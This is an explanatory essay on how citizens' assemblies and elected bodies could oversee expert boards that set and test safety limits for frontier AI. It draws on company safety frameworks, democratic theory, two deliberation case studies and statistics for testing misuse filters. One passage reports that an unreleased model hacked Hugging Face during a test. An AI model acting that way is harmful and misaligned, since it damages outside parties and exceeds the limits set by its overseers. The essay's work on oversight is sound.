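# How Citizens' Assemblies and Elected Bodies Could Oversee Expert Boards on Frontier AI

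## Who makes the decisions about frontier AI today?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge", so a model can lose the label as newer ones overtake it. A small group of companies, known as developers, trains these models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their newest models can find and exploit security flaws with little human help, and the developers are preparing for possible harms as large as a pandemic.

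Developers make most decisions about frontier AI models, with advice from specialists they employ or invite. Under public oversight, a body answerable to citizens would set the limits within which the specialists work and hold them to account afterwards.

An expert board is a body of specialists that assesses, advises on or decides technical questions under a mandate, which is a written statement of what the board must achieve, may do and may not do. In many countries, for example, politicians set an inflation target and a central bank committee sets the interest rate. This is delegation, because the politicians hand over the decision but keep the right to change its terms or take it back. Accountability is the board's duty to report and justify its conduct to a body that can impose consequences, so a board whose published reports nobody has the power to act on is transparent but not accountable.

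A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lot, a method called sortition, to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. Courts have long picked jurors in much the same way, though assembly organisers usually add quotas so that the group resembles the population. An oversight assembly is any public body, elected or chosen by lot, that gives an expert board its mandate and reviews its conduct. The specialists inside the AI companies answer to executives and directors rather than to an oversight assembly.

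### Five decisions

With each new generation of models, the large developers decide whether to train a stronger model, whether staff may use it inside the company, whether to release it, whether its safeguards are good enough, and whether to halt. They make these choices under a safety framework, a company policy in which the developer names the catastrophic risks it watches for, describes how it tests for them, and commits itself, more or less firmly, to a response. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI.

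Frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are measured abilities of a model that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, lists thresholds first among the components that the twelve policies share. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI). A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. At High, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before release. At Critical, it also needs them during development, and it must halt further development until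 it has set out safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

Developers differ considerably in how early they apply these checks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards against misuse only before a model with dangerous misuse capabilities is released outside the company. For internal use and further training, Google need only judge that it has adequately protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Models that can speed up AI research also need safeguards for high-risk internal uses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers internal use through published risk reports. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than the models it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff may therefore be using the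 model before anyone outside learns of the danger.

Who actually decides is easier to show side by side.

| Developer and version | Who advises | Who decides | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Internal experts, and usually trusted outside parties | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, and must approve it in one case |
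| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | OpenAI's leadership | A committee of the company's board oversees the decisions |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Internal experts, and external ones "as needed" | The governance section names no office | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates to the framework |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors. The trust and the board must both approve when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company's own model adds little danger because rivals' models pose the same danger anyway. At OpenAI, advisers send their guidance to the company's leadership "for final decisions", according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

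No government or public assembly is listed as a decision-maker. Narayanan and colleagues compared who would govern under five American proposals. OpenAI's 2023 proposal gave nearly every task to its own teams, with roles for some outside testers and a safety board shared with Microsoft. A rival plan from civil-society groups gave large parts of the work to Congress, federal agencies and independent auditors.

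### A threshold in use

OpenAI went through the whole procedure in August 2026 with a model called Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that early that month the company announced it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before release.

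On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework because the existing one no longer fitted the systems it was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest training run on hold. New monitoring, compulsory for its most capable training runs, would use roughly 20% extra computing power. The changes were made partly because a different unreleased OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been running the monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

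On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. It was the first model the company had classified at that level. Two days later, OpenAI released it to the public with strengthened protections (*Safety overview*, 2026).

OpenAI took its own rule seriously enough to give up training time and a fifth more computing power. But it also wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the result, chose how long to pause and began redrafting the rules partway through. Its duty to halt ends once it is satisfied with the safeguards it has specified. Outside evaluators were promised a chance to test the model, but not the power to stop its release.

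### From company policy to law

Legislators in the European Union and California have built on these documents, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) summarises both regimes. Under the EU's AI Act, developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a framework that also covers internal use of their models, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

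California's law puts legal force behind a company's promises, which is a real gain, but the company still chooses what to promise. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, and it will be hard to show that a developer has broken a commitment to "consider" a pause. Developers may even have a reason to write vaguer commitments than before, since a regulator can now fine them for breaking precise ones. The European approach gives a public office more influence over the content of commitments, because the criteria come from outside the company.

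### What the frameworks commit companies to

The most detailed assessment of how loose the promises are in practice comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A score of 0% means that the company does not mention the matter, and 100% means exemplary treatment. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

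The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall can't be explained by how young the field is. The gap between the median and the best existing practice was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best practice would have earned 75%.

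The scores on risk tolerance matter most for public oversight. Risk tolerance is the greatest probability of a stated harm that a company or society is prepared to accept. No company documented a process for setting one. All scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input except Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), which earned 10% for referring to research and to information shared in industry forums, neither of which is public input. Several companies had described the harms they wanted to prevent. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say how likely such an event would have to be before the company stopped.

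Commitments to stop were also weak. No company scored above 50% for having a clear policy to pause development when safeguards fall short, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact percentages. SaferAI chose the weights and the benchmark, which it describes as aspirational. It also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers graded only what the companies had written down, so a company could score better or worse than its actual practices deserve. Most of these problems don't affect the finding on risk tolerance, which is based on a topic being missing from the documents. That is much easier to agree on than whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, and changing the weights would not alter the finding.

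The sample also makes the industry look better than it is. Six companies that had promised a framework at Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published one, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one.

### Revisions since the study

Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. In the older versions, it committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. GovAI's analysts lean towards approval because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments a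 company won't keep, but they add that the net effect depends on how Anthropic acts and how its rivals respond.

Outside scrutiny has moved the other way. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they have 30 days after receiving the report to comment, and the executives may have approved it by then. Unless the trust requests a review, one is required only if a model has passed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information.

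The April 2026 version of Google's policy adds a lower tier of thresholds, for significant rather than severe harm, and describes internal governance in a single paragraph. As of August, OpenAI had announced a rewrite of its policy but not published it. Under both Anthropic's and Google's procedures, the company itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and determine whose safety arguments are adequate.

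### What the public wants, and whom it trusts

Nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, according to polling cited in June in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026). Rose, a visiting fellow at Georgetown University who used to work at Meta, writes that pollsters keep finding worries about jobs, mental health, misinformation and the environment. The companies' frameworks focus instead on weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving AI. Developers handle some everyday harms under other policies, but a framework could work perfectly and still leave most of the public's worries unaddressed.

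Rose reports one survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to handle AI safeguards. Democrats and independents were much less trusting of the federal government, which Rose attributes to Republican control of Washington. If Rose is right, trust in any elected overseer may rise and fall with elections.

The survey offers little support for keeping the current arrangements. Respondents preferred independent experts, but OpenAI's advisory group consists of its own leaders, and two staff members have the final say at Anthropic. A preference for experts over politicians also does not settle who should appoint the experts, or who should tell them how much risk to accept.

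## Why should citizens have authority over technical decisions?

One view is that experts alone should decide how much risk to accept, because they understand the subject and most people don't. Plato wanted philosophers to rule for much the same reason, and political theorists call the idea guardianship. The American political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) tested it on nuclear strategy in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture condensed from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. Few policies are as complex and none could affect more people, so the case for expert rule should be strongest there.

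### The argument for guardians

Premise by premise, the argument runs like this:

1. Governing well takes moral understanding of the public good, technical knowledge of how to achieve it, and virtue, meaning the will to pursue it ahead of one's own interests.
2. On complex matters, most citizens lack at least some of these.
3. A minority has enough of all three, or could acquire enough through training.
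4. That minority should therefore rule.

Dahl agrees that governing takes all three qualities but doubts that any minority combines them. Nuclear planners have to decide whether it is right to risk a war to deter one, which targets it is acceptable to hit, and whether surrender could ever be better than fighting on. Facts about missiles are relevant to these questions but can't settle them. Dahl sees no reason to think that the small circle of officials who made American nuclear policy had any special moral ability, and he suspects that specializing might even have dulled their moral sense.

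Suppose one strategy has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if it fails, almost everyone in the United States dies. Another is much less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. Specialists can try to estimate the probabilities, but Dahl argues that there is no expert answer to which gamble a country should take. A safety framework for frontier AI involves the same kind of choice. An evaluator may be able to estimate how likely a model is to help someone kill thousands of people, but has no special expertise in deciding whether one chance in ten thousand is too high.

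Experts are also no more consistent about risk than anyone else. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a flu that would otherwise kill 600. One would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain rescue, but when the researchers worded the same options differently, most chose the gamble. The wording affected sophisticated respondents as much as naive ones. This weakens the case for leaving decisions to expert guardians, but citizens are susceptible too, so whoever words an assembly's questions could influence its answer.

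The attack on experts' technical knowledge is weaker. Dahl points out that the United States put several warheads on each missile although critics, relying mostly on common sense, warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. In 1982 the warning centre for North American air defence still had no reliable emergency power supply. These examples come to mind because they went wrong. They show that experts make mistakes, but not that anyone else would have made fewer.

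On virtue, the important distinction is between delegating power and giving it away. Guardians hold power permanently, and if they abuse it the people's only remedy is revolution. An expert board with a mandate holds only delegated power, so Dahl's argument is compatible with giving it a great deal of work. AI developers are neither guardians nor delegates, because legislatures can still restrain them but no public ever delegated to them the decision about how much danger is acceptable.

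Dahl adds that people who govern themselves learn from their mistakes. That is a poor argument about nuclear war, or about any AI disaster from which there is no recovery. Arms Control Wonk (2016), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes a 1953 essay in which Dahl called it a plain fact that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy.

### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better does not entitle people to rule. A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat without having any right to control the patient's diet. Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. He holds that authority over other people requires a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

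They disagree much less about who can test a model for hacking ability. Estlund's point therefore counts against letting experts set society's risk tolerance but has little force against letting them run the tests. Estlund also thinks democracy's authority depends partly on its tendency to make decent decisions, so a public body that repeatedly made bad ones would weaken its claim to be obeyed.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour in "Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens" (2012). Citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, and experts work out the means. Experts may pursue their own aims without citizens being able to tell, so Christiano relies on officials, journalists and specialists in neighbouring fields, who understand enough of an expert's work to notice when something is wrong. This works best when there are plenty of such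 people outside the organisation concerned, but in frontier AI many of them work for the developers.

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that large, diverse groups tend to make better decisions than small groups of the most able people. Her argument rests partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. The best individual problem-solvers often think alike, so they get stuck in the same places on a hard problem, while randomly selected competent people get stuck in different places and can help each other past them.

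The theorem has demanding conditions. Everyone must be reasonably competent, everyone must agree on what counts as a better solution, and whenever one person is stuck, someone else must be able to see an improvement. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the result follows almost entirely from these assumptions. An assembly on AI would lack agreement on what counts as better. Landemore's argument gives more reason to expect a mixed group to raise considerations that specialists overlook than to trust its final vote on a technical question.

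None of these arguments establishes which citizens should decide. Cristina Lafont objects that a small assembly asks everyone else to defer to it blindly. People outside the country have no say. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, an article on nuclear weapons and democracy, argues that no single state can govern such weapons democratically, because their use would affect people everywhere. The same problem applies to a national assembly overseeing AI models that people use worldwide.

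### The case against public control

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that people have a right to competent decisions when the stakes are high. A jury that ignored or did not understand the evidence would wrong the defendant even if its vote were fair. Brennan thinks voters are often like that jury. One vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, and most don't. His alternative is epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. This could mean a test for voters, extra votes for the better informed, or a council of experts with the power to veto laws.

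Brennan compares real institutions and would choose whichever performs better, so replying that experts are biased too doesn't answer him. But the complaint about incentives applies mainly to mass elections. Someone on a panel of a few hundred, with weeks to study one question and a vote that might matter, has much more reason to pay attention. Researchers can check whether such people then decide competently.

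In "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2022), Johannes Himmelreich makes five objections to calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. The demand rests on weak grounds, since many of these decisions don't need democratic approval. Wider participation would duplicate the work of existing institutions, such as legislatures and regulators. Participation takes time and money that not everybody can spare, so it can produce new injustices. The people who take part may overlook important moral problems. And more participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that campaigners care about.

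The objection about weak grounds looks right for ordinary product design, because a company that changes the tone of its chatbot isn't ruling anyone. It is weaker when a company accepts some probability of a mass-casualty attack on behalf of people who never agreed to it. The other objections also lose some force if the public decides a few large questions and leaves the rest to specialists. Himmelreich ends by recommending that governments make the administration of AI more democratic, which comes close to having an elected body oversee an expert board.

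Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, adds two practical arguments for expert leadership: exaggerated fears and hopes distort what the public knows about AI, and deliberation moves more slowly than the technology develops. Ter-Minassian still concludes that many important decisions concern effects on society, which people can discuss without deep technical knowledge. Public input has done real damage in some technical fields. In the two cases below, it had a fair chance to work.

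### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

In the mid-1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some of them worried that dangerous microbes might escape. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines that ranked laboratories by level of containment, from P1, the lowest, to P4. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Current Opinion*, a piece in the magazine of Science for the People, a group of activist scientists that had taken up the issue, reports that after two public hearings the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council also called for a review board.

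City manager James Sullivan chose the board's members and explained his choice in a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists because scientists were divided and most had already made up their minds.

Nine residents joined the board, none of them a research scientist. They included a former mayor who ran a business, a former city councillor, a structural engineer, a nurse who was also a social worker, a nun who worked for a hospital's board of directors, and a doctor specialising in infectious diseases. The city's health commissioner was the first chair. The members were lay people in molecular biology, but at least four of the nine worked in health or hospitals, and Sullivan had hand-picked them. Their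 work is therefore weak evidence of what nine people chosen by lot would have managed.

The members had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. They received the NIH guidelines and a large amount of material from both sides. They could ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and biohazard committee reports, and could hire scientific consultants if the city manager approved.

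In January 1977 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions, some of which it took from other groups' reports. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, asked two Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, what they thought of the board. Both were impressed. Even Wald, who opposed the research, said that the board had "exercised sober judgement".

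Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the city council turned the recommendations into law the following month. The rules went further than the national ones. According to the National Library of Medicine, biohazard committees had to include representatives of laboratory technicians as well as scientists, and researchers had to have specific safety training. Technicians are the people most likely to be present when something spills, and including them is the kind of improvement that Landemore's argument would predict from a mixed group, although the available accounts don't establish who first suggested it.

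The city then created a standing citizens' committee to oversee the research. In December 1977, three members of the original board advised the committee on how to do this, as the student reporter Erik Dahl described in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (1977). Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the rules at least didn't drive the research away.

### South Korea's unfinished reactors

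The South Korean case comes closer to a test of ordinary citizens, because its panel was far larger and its organisers used random selection. Moon Jae-in won the presidency in 2017 after promising to stop work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6 (also spelled Shin-Kori). Builders had finished 28.8% of the project. After an outcry, Moon put the question to a public deliberation and promised to accept the result. The operator suspended construction for three months, at an expected cost of about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* (2017).

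A nine-member committee led by a former Supreme Court judge ran the process, with interest groups from both sides excluded. It began with a telephone survey of 20,006 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part. The committee drew 500 of these, balanced by age, sex and existing opinion. According to Participedia, a public database of participation exercises, 478 came to the orientation and 471 stayed to the end.

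Over 33 days the participants studied a 70-page sourcebook and 11 video lectures. Each side wrote its own chapter, and the committee reversed the order of the chapters in half the copies. A panel of experts checked the numbers in them but not the other arguments. The participants then met for three days to hear presentations from both sides, talk in groups of nine or ten, and put questions to the experts. Opinion moved as follows, according to Choi, in *Innovations in Managing Intractable Public Conflicts*:

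| Stage | Resume construction | Stop for good | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Panel, partway through | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Panel, at the end | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Panel, final choice | 59.5% | 40.5% | none |

(Choi prints 35.4% where the table has 39.4%, but the changes listed beside it only add up with the higher figure.)

*Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) also gives the official result. *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (The Diplomat, 2017) gives 59.2% for resuming, which must be a slip, since that and the other side's 40.5% don't add up to 100%. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) reports 275 people in favour and 196 against, or 58.4% in favour. The committee presumably weighted the answers to match the population. The margin of error was 3.6 points, according to *S.Korea survey backs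 restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* (VnExpress, 2017), so the majority holds on either count.

The lead for resuming construction grew from 9 points to 19, but in net terms the deliberation mostly helped undecided people make up their minds. They split in much the same way as people who already had an opinion in the telephone survey, 57% of whom wanted to resume. Some of this might have happened anyway, because the country was arguing about the reactors on television at the time. In *Why deliberative polling?*, James Fishkin, who invented the method, had suggested interviewing a control group at the end, but none of the committee's four surveys included one.

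The panel was also asked about nuclear power more broadly, and 53.2% wanted the country to reduce its use in the long run, while 35.5% wanted to keep relying on it. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* (2017), an essay by a supporter of Moon's energy policy, says this contradicts the panel's support for finishing the two reactors. It blames the sunk cost fallacy, which is the mistake of carrying on because of money already spent, and a tendency to avoid extreme options. Those could be part of the explanation, but finishing two reactors and building fewer afterwards is a consistent policy. Having less left to build is a good reason to finish them, even though past spending is not.

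Other complaints are harder to dismiss. Participants felt that an hour was too short for a group of nine or ten, especially because they spent much of it agreeing on a single question for the experts. The Diplomat adds that the process gave too little weight to people living near the plant.

Kim and Yim found that participants' written answers mentioned local matters, including compensation for residents, 189 times, although the course materials had barely mentioned compensation. Shortly before the last survey, a speaker against the reactors had described the suffering of people living near nuclear plants. Kim and Yim conclude that the latest thing participants heard had swayed them, but they can't prove it, since participants may have cared about these residents all along. The speaker's side still lost the vote.

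There is also some evidence that the method doesn't favour the industry. Matsui (2020) reports that support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly when Japan ran a similar exercise in 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster.

Moon accepted the result within days and asked his supporters to respect it (World Nuclear News, *South Korean president accepts public decision*, 2017). Construction resumed, though the reactors, now called Saeul 3 and 4, are years late. Unit 3 started up in April 2026, but shutdowns in August and September interrupted its tests, and the regulator is due to decide this month on a licence for unit 4 (World Nuclear Association, *South Korea*).

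The panel's preference for less nuclear power did not last. Moon ruled out new reactors, but the next president, Yoon Suk-yeol, scrapped the phase-out in 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Operating permit issued for South Korea's Saeul 3*. In January 2026 a later government confirmed plans for two more large reactors, and KBS World's *Nucléaire : le gouvernement prévoit la construction de deux réacteurs* (2026) cites a ministry survey in which over 60% of respondents approved. The operator chose a site in June, according to World Nuclear News' *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build* (2026). The public may well have changed its mind since 2017, but the panel's vote on a project already under way still outlasted its vote on the direction of policy.

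### One question at a time

Both cases support the limited claim that people without specialist training, given time and evidence from both sides, can reach a defensible decision on a technical matter. Each body, though, had only one question to answer. The Korean panel considered two reactors of a known design that the regulator had already approved. The Cambridge board could start from national guidelines with four defined levels of containment. Neither had to set a general risk tolerance or supervise experts whose subject was changing every month. Cambridge's standing committee came closer to supervision, but the board's success is little evidence of how well that committee did its work.

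The Cambridge moratorium and the Korean suspension also stopped the work first, so the facts stayed roughly the same while people studied them. The Korean process then took about three months, and the Cambridge board took about five. OpenAI released Astra roughly one month after announcing that the model might have reached its Critical threshold. An assembly working at the Korean pace would have finished about two months after the release, unless it had the power to make the company wait.

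## Which decisions belong to an assembly and which to an expert board?

An assembly that needs three months for one question can't rule on every new model, so it has to settle more general questions in advance and leave individual cases to specialists. Under the standard proposal, the public body decides how much risk is acceptable, and experts measure whether a particular system stays within that limit. This applies Christiano's division between aims and means to risk. Regulators of chemicals and aircraft used versions of it long before anyone needed it for AI.

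### Where the division comes from

Its best-known statement is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), by a committee of the US National Research Council, which regulators call the Red Book. Congress had asked for the study after disputes over whether agencies were slanting their scientific findings on suspected carcinogens to fit the rules they wanted. The committee distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how likely a substance is to harm people and how badly, from risk management, which decides what to do about it given costs, law and politics. It wanted agencies to keep the two apart in their reasoning, but advised against putting them in separate institutions, since assessors and regulators need to talk to each other.

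The committee also admitted that assessment is not pure science. A study of rats on high doses doesn't settle what low doses do to people, so somebody has to choose a rule for extrapolating. The committee found many such choices and wanted agencies to write down their preferred answers in advance. People who cite the Red Book for a clean split between facts and values tend to leave this out. A second committee of the Council went further in *Understanding Risk* (1996), arguing that affected people should have a say in how analysts frame a problem, not only in what officials do with the result.

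*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk while companies must show that they meet it. American nuclear operators must show that the chance of reactor failure is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The French limit is ten times stricter, although the physics is the same in both countries, so at least part of the difference must be a choice about how cautious to be. But experts staff these agencies and no assembly set either limit, so the precedents support giving this decision to a public agency more than giving it to lay citizens.

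Levy and Perl (2026) formalize the division for AI in *Bounding the Black Box*. In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of inputs over which the system has to work, ε. In the second stage, the developer runs statistical tests and calculates an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. The system is certified if the bound is no higher than δ. Testers don't need access to the model's internals, and anyone can repeat the test with the same δ and ε.

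Testers take one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies, with added glare or scratches. For each copy, they record how confident the network is in its highest-scoring wrong answer. They check that these scores follow a normal distribution, then use it to calculate how often a random alteration would cause an error. They repeat this for many inputs, average the results to get a failure rate for a whole category, and use Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

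Levy and Perl argue that nobody can derive δ, the acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, from engineering, and that developers must not choose it. They call for public deliberation on it. Their precedent is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which they credit largely to decades of deliberation among experts. It therefore shows that a society can accept an explicit limit, but not that the public can set one.

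The method also fits frontier AI poorly so far. Levy and Perl illustrate it with an automatic emergency brake. The method treats failures as random accidents and doesn't cover deliberate attackers, who are one of the main worries in developers' safety frameworks. When testers add typing errors to the text that a language model reads, the scores often don't follow a normal distribution, and then the formal guarantee doesn't hold.

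### Risk tolerance and capability threshold

An assembly could set a limit on harm or a limit on models. A risk tolerance might state that a new model may raise the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by at most one in a million. A capability threshold might be the point at which a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gave the first detailed account of how the two should fit together. ("Risk threshold" is their term for a risk tolerance.)

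They recommend that a company first state how much risk is acceptable. The company would then build risk models, which trace how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm, and set each capability threshold at the point where the risk would exceed that level without added safeguards. Day to day, it would rely mainly on these thresholds.

Thresholds are set on capabilities instead of risk because people can test what a model does far more reliably than they can estimate the risk it poses. Risk is hard to estimate because there is little data on past AI disasters, and because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. A company that had to compare its own risk estimate with a fixed limit would also be tempted to produce low estimates. But unless someone sets an acceptable level of risk, nobody can tell whether capability thresholds are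 strict enough, and the thresholds for hacking and biology may permit very different amounts of risk.

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate people to set the risk tolerance. Whoever sets it must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of reducing a risk should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Other industries offer limited guidance, because most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere. The limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country.

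Even an agreed risk limit depends on which dangers it covers. US rocket launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic release and blast. They now allow 100 in a million for all three together. The total is about the same, but a launch can now pose far more of one danger if it poses less of the others. An assembly that set one tolerance for "AI risk" would similarly leave someone else to decide how to divide that risk among different dangers.

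By 2026 specialists broadly accepted the distinction between the two kinds of limit but had not closed the gap between them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers' capability thresholds indicate possible harm but often don't account for how likely it is, and that developers often leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires. Many also judge marginal risk against a baseline that moves with every release, such as a competitor's latest model, so total risk can rise gradually even though no single model looks unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues list tying limits to actual harm as an open problem and include affected members of the public among those who should work on it.

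Experts are less sure about the public's role. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists about 98 statements in autumn 2024. Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. If the survey's charts list options from least to most popular, as they appear to, the public ranked last among six possible sources of input, one place behind the AI companies. Experts may not be the best judges of how much say other people should have, but an assembly would need their cooperation.

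At this stage, it makes sense for the assembly to set the risk tolerance and the board to set the capability thresholds. The weak point is the risk model that connects them. If the board can't say with any confidence how an AI model's skill in biology translates into deaths, it can set a lenient threshold under a strict tolerance even if everyone is honest.

### One failure in 10,000

A board can test a narrower limit directly, which avoids the problem of the risk model. Suppose an assembly decides that a filter meant to block requests for help with biological weapons may miss at most 1 in 10,000 of them. The board can then send the filter a large number of these requests and count the misses.

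If the true failure rate is p, the chance that the filter blocks all of n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The board wants to run enough tests that a filter right at the limit would have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

About 30,000 tests without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below the assembly's limit. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives about 46,000 tests for 99% confidence. If the board allows one failure, it needs about 47,400 tests even at 95% confidence.

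The assembly chose the maximum failure rate, 1 in 10,000, but not whether the board should require 95% or 99% confidence that a filter meets it. At 99%, the board is less likely to approve a bad filter but more likely to reject a good one. A filter that fails once in 20,000 requests is twice as good as the assembly asked for. It has only a 22% chance of getting through the 30,000 tests needed for 95% confidence without a failure, and a 10% chance of getting through the 46,000 needed for 99%. Either way, the board will probably reject a filter that satisfies the assembly. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a biological attack would be and how much people lose when a useful model is delayed, so statistics can't settle it.

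Retests matter too, because a filter exactly at the limit has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests at 95% confidence, if each test uses a fresh set of requests. The choice of formula makes an even bigger difference. Hoeffding's inequality, in its usual form, would require about 150 million clean tests instead of 30,000, because it doesn't take into account that failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality's bounds are conservative. For the one-in-a-billion limit in their braking example, it would require more than two billion billion samples at 99% confidence, which no developer could collect.

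The choice of test cases can reverse the result. Suppose 95% of dangerous requests are asked plainly, and the filter catches all of them. The other 5% come from skilled users who disguise what they want, and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 of those. The overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the board tests only disguised requests, the same filter fails at ten times the limit. Both measurements are correct, and the board's choice between them will depend on whether it cares more about the typical user or the most dangerous one.

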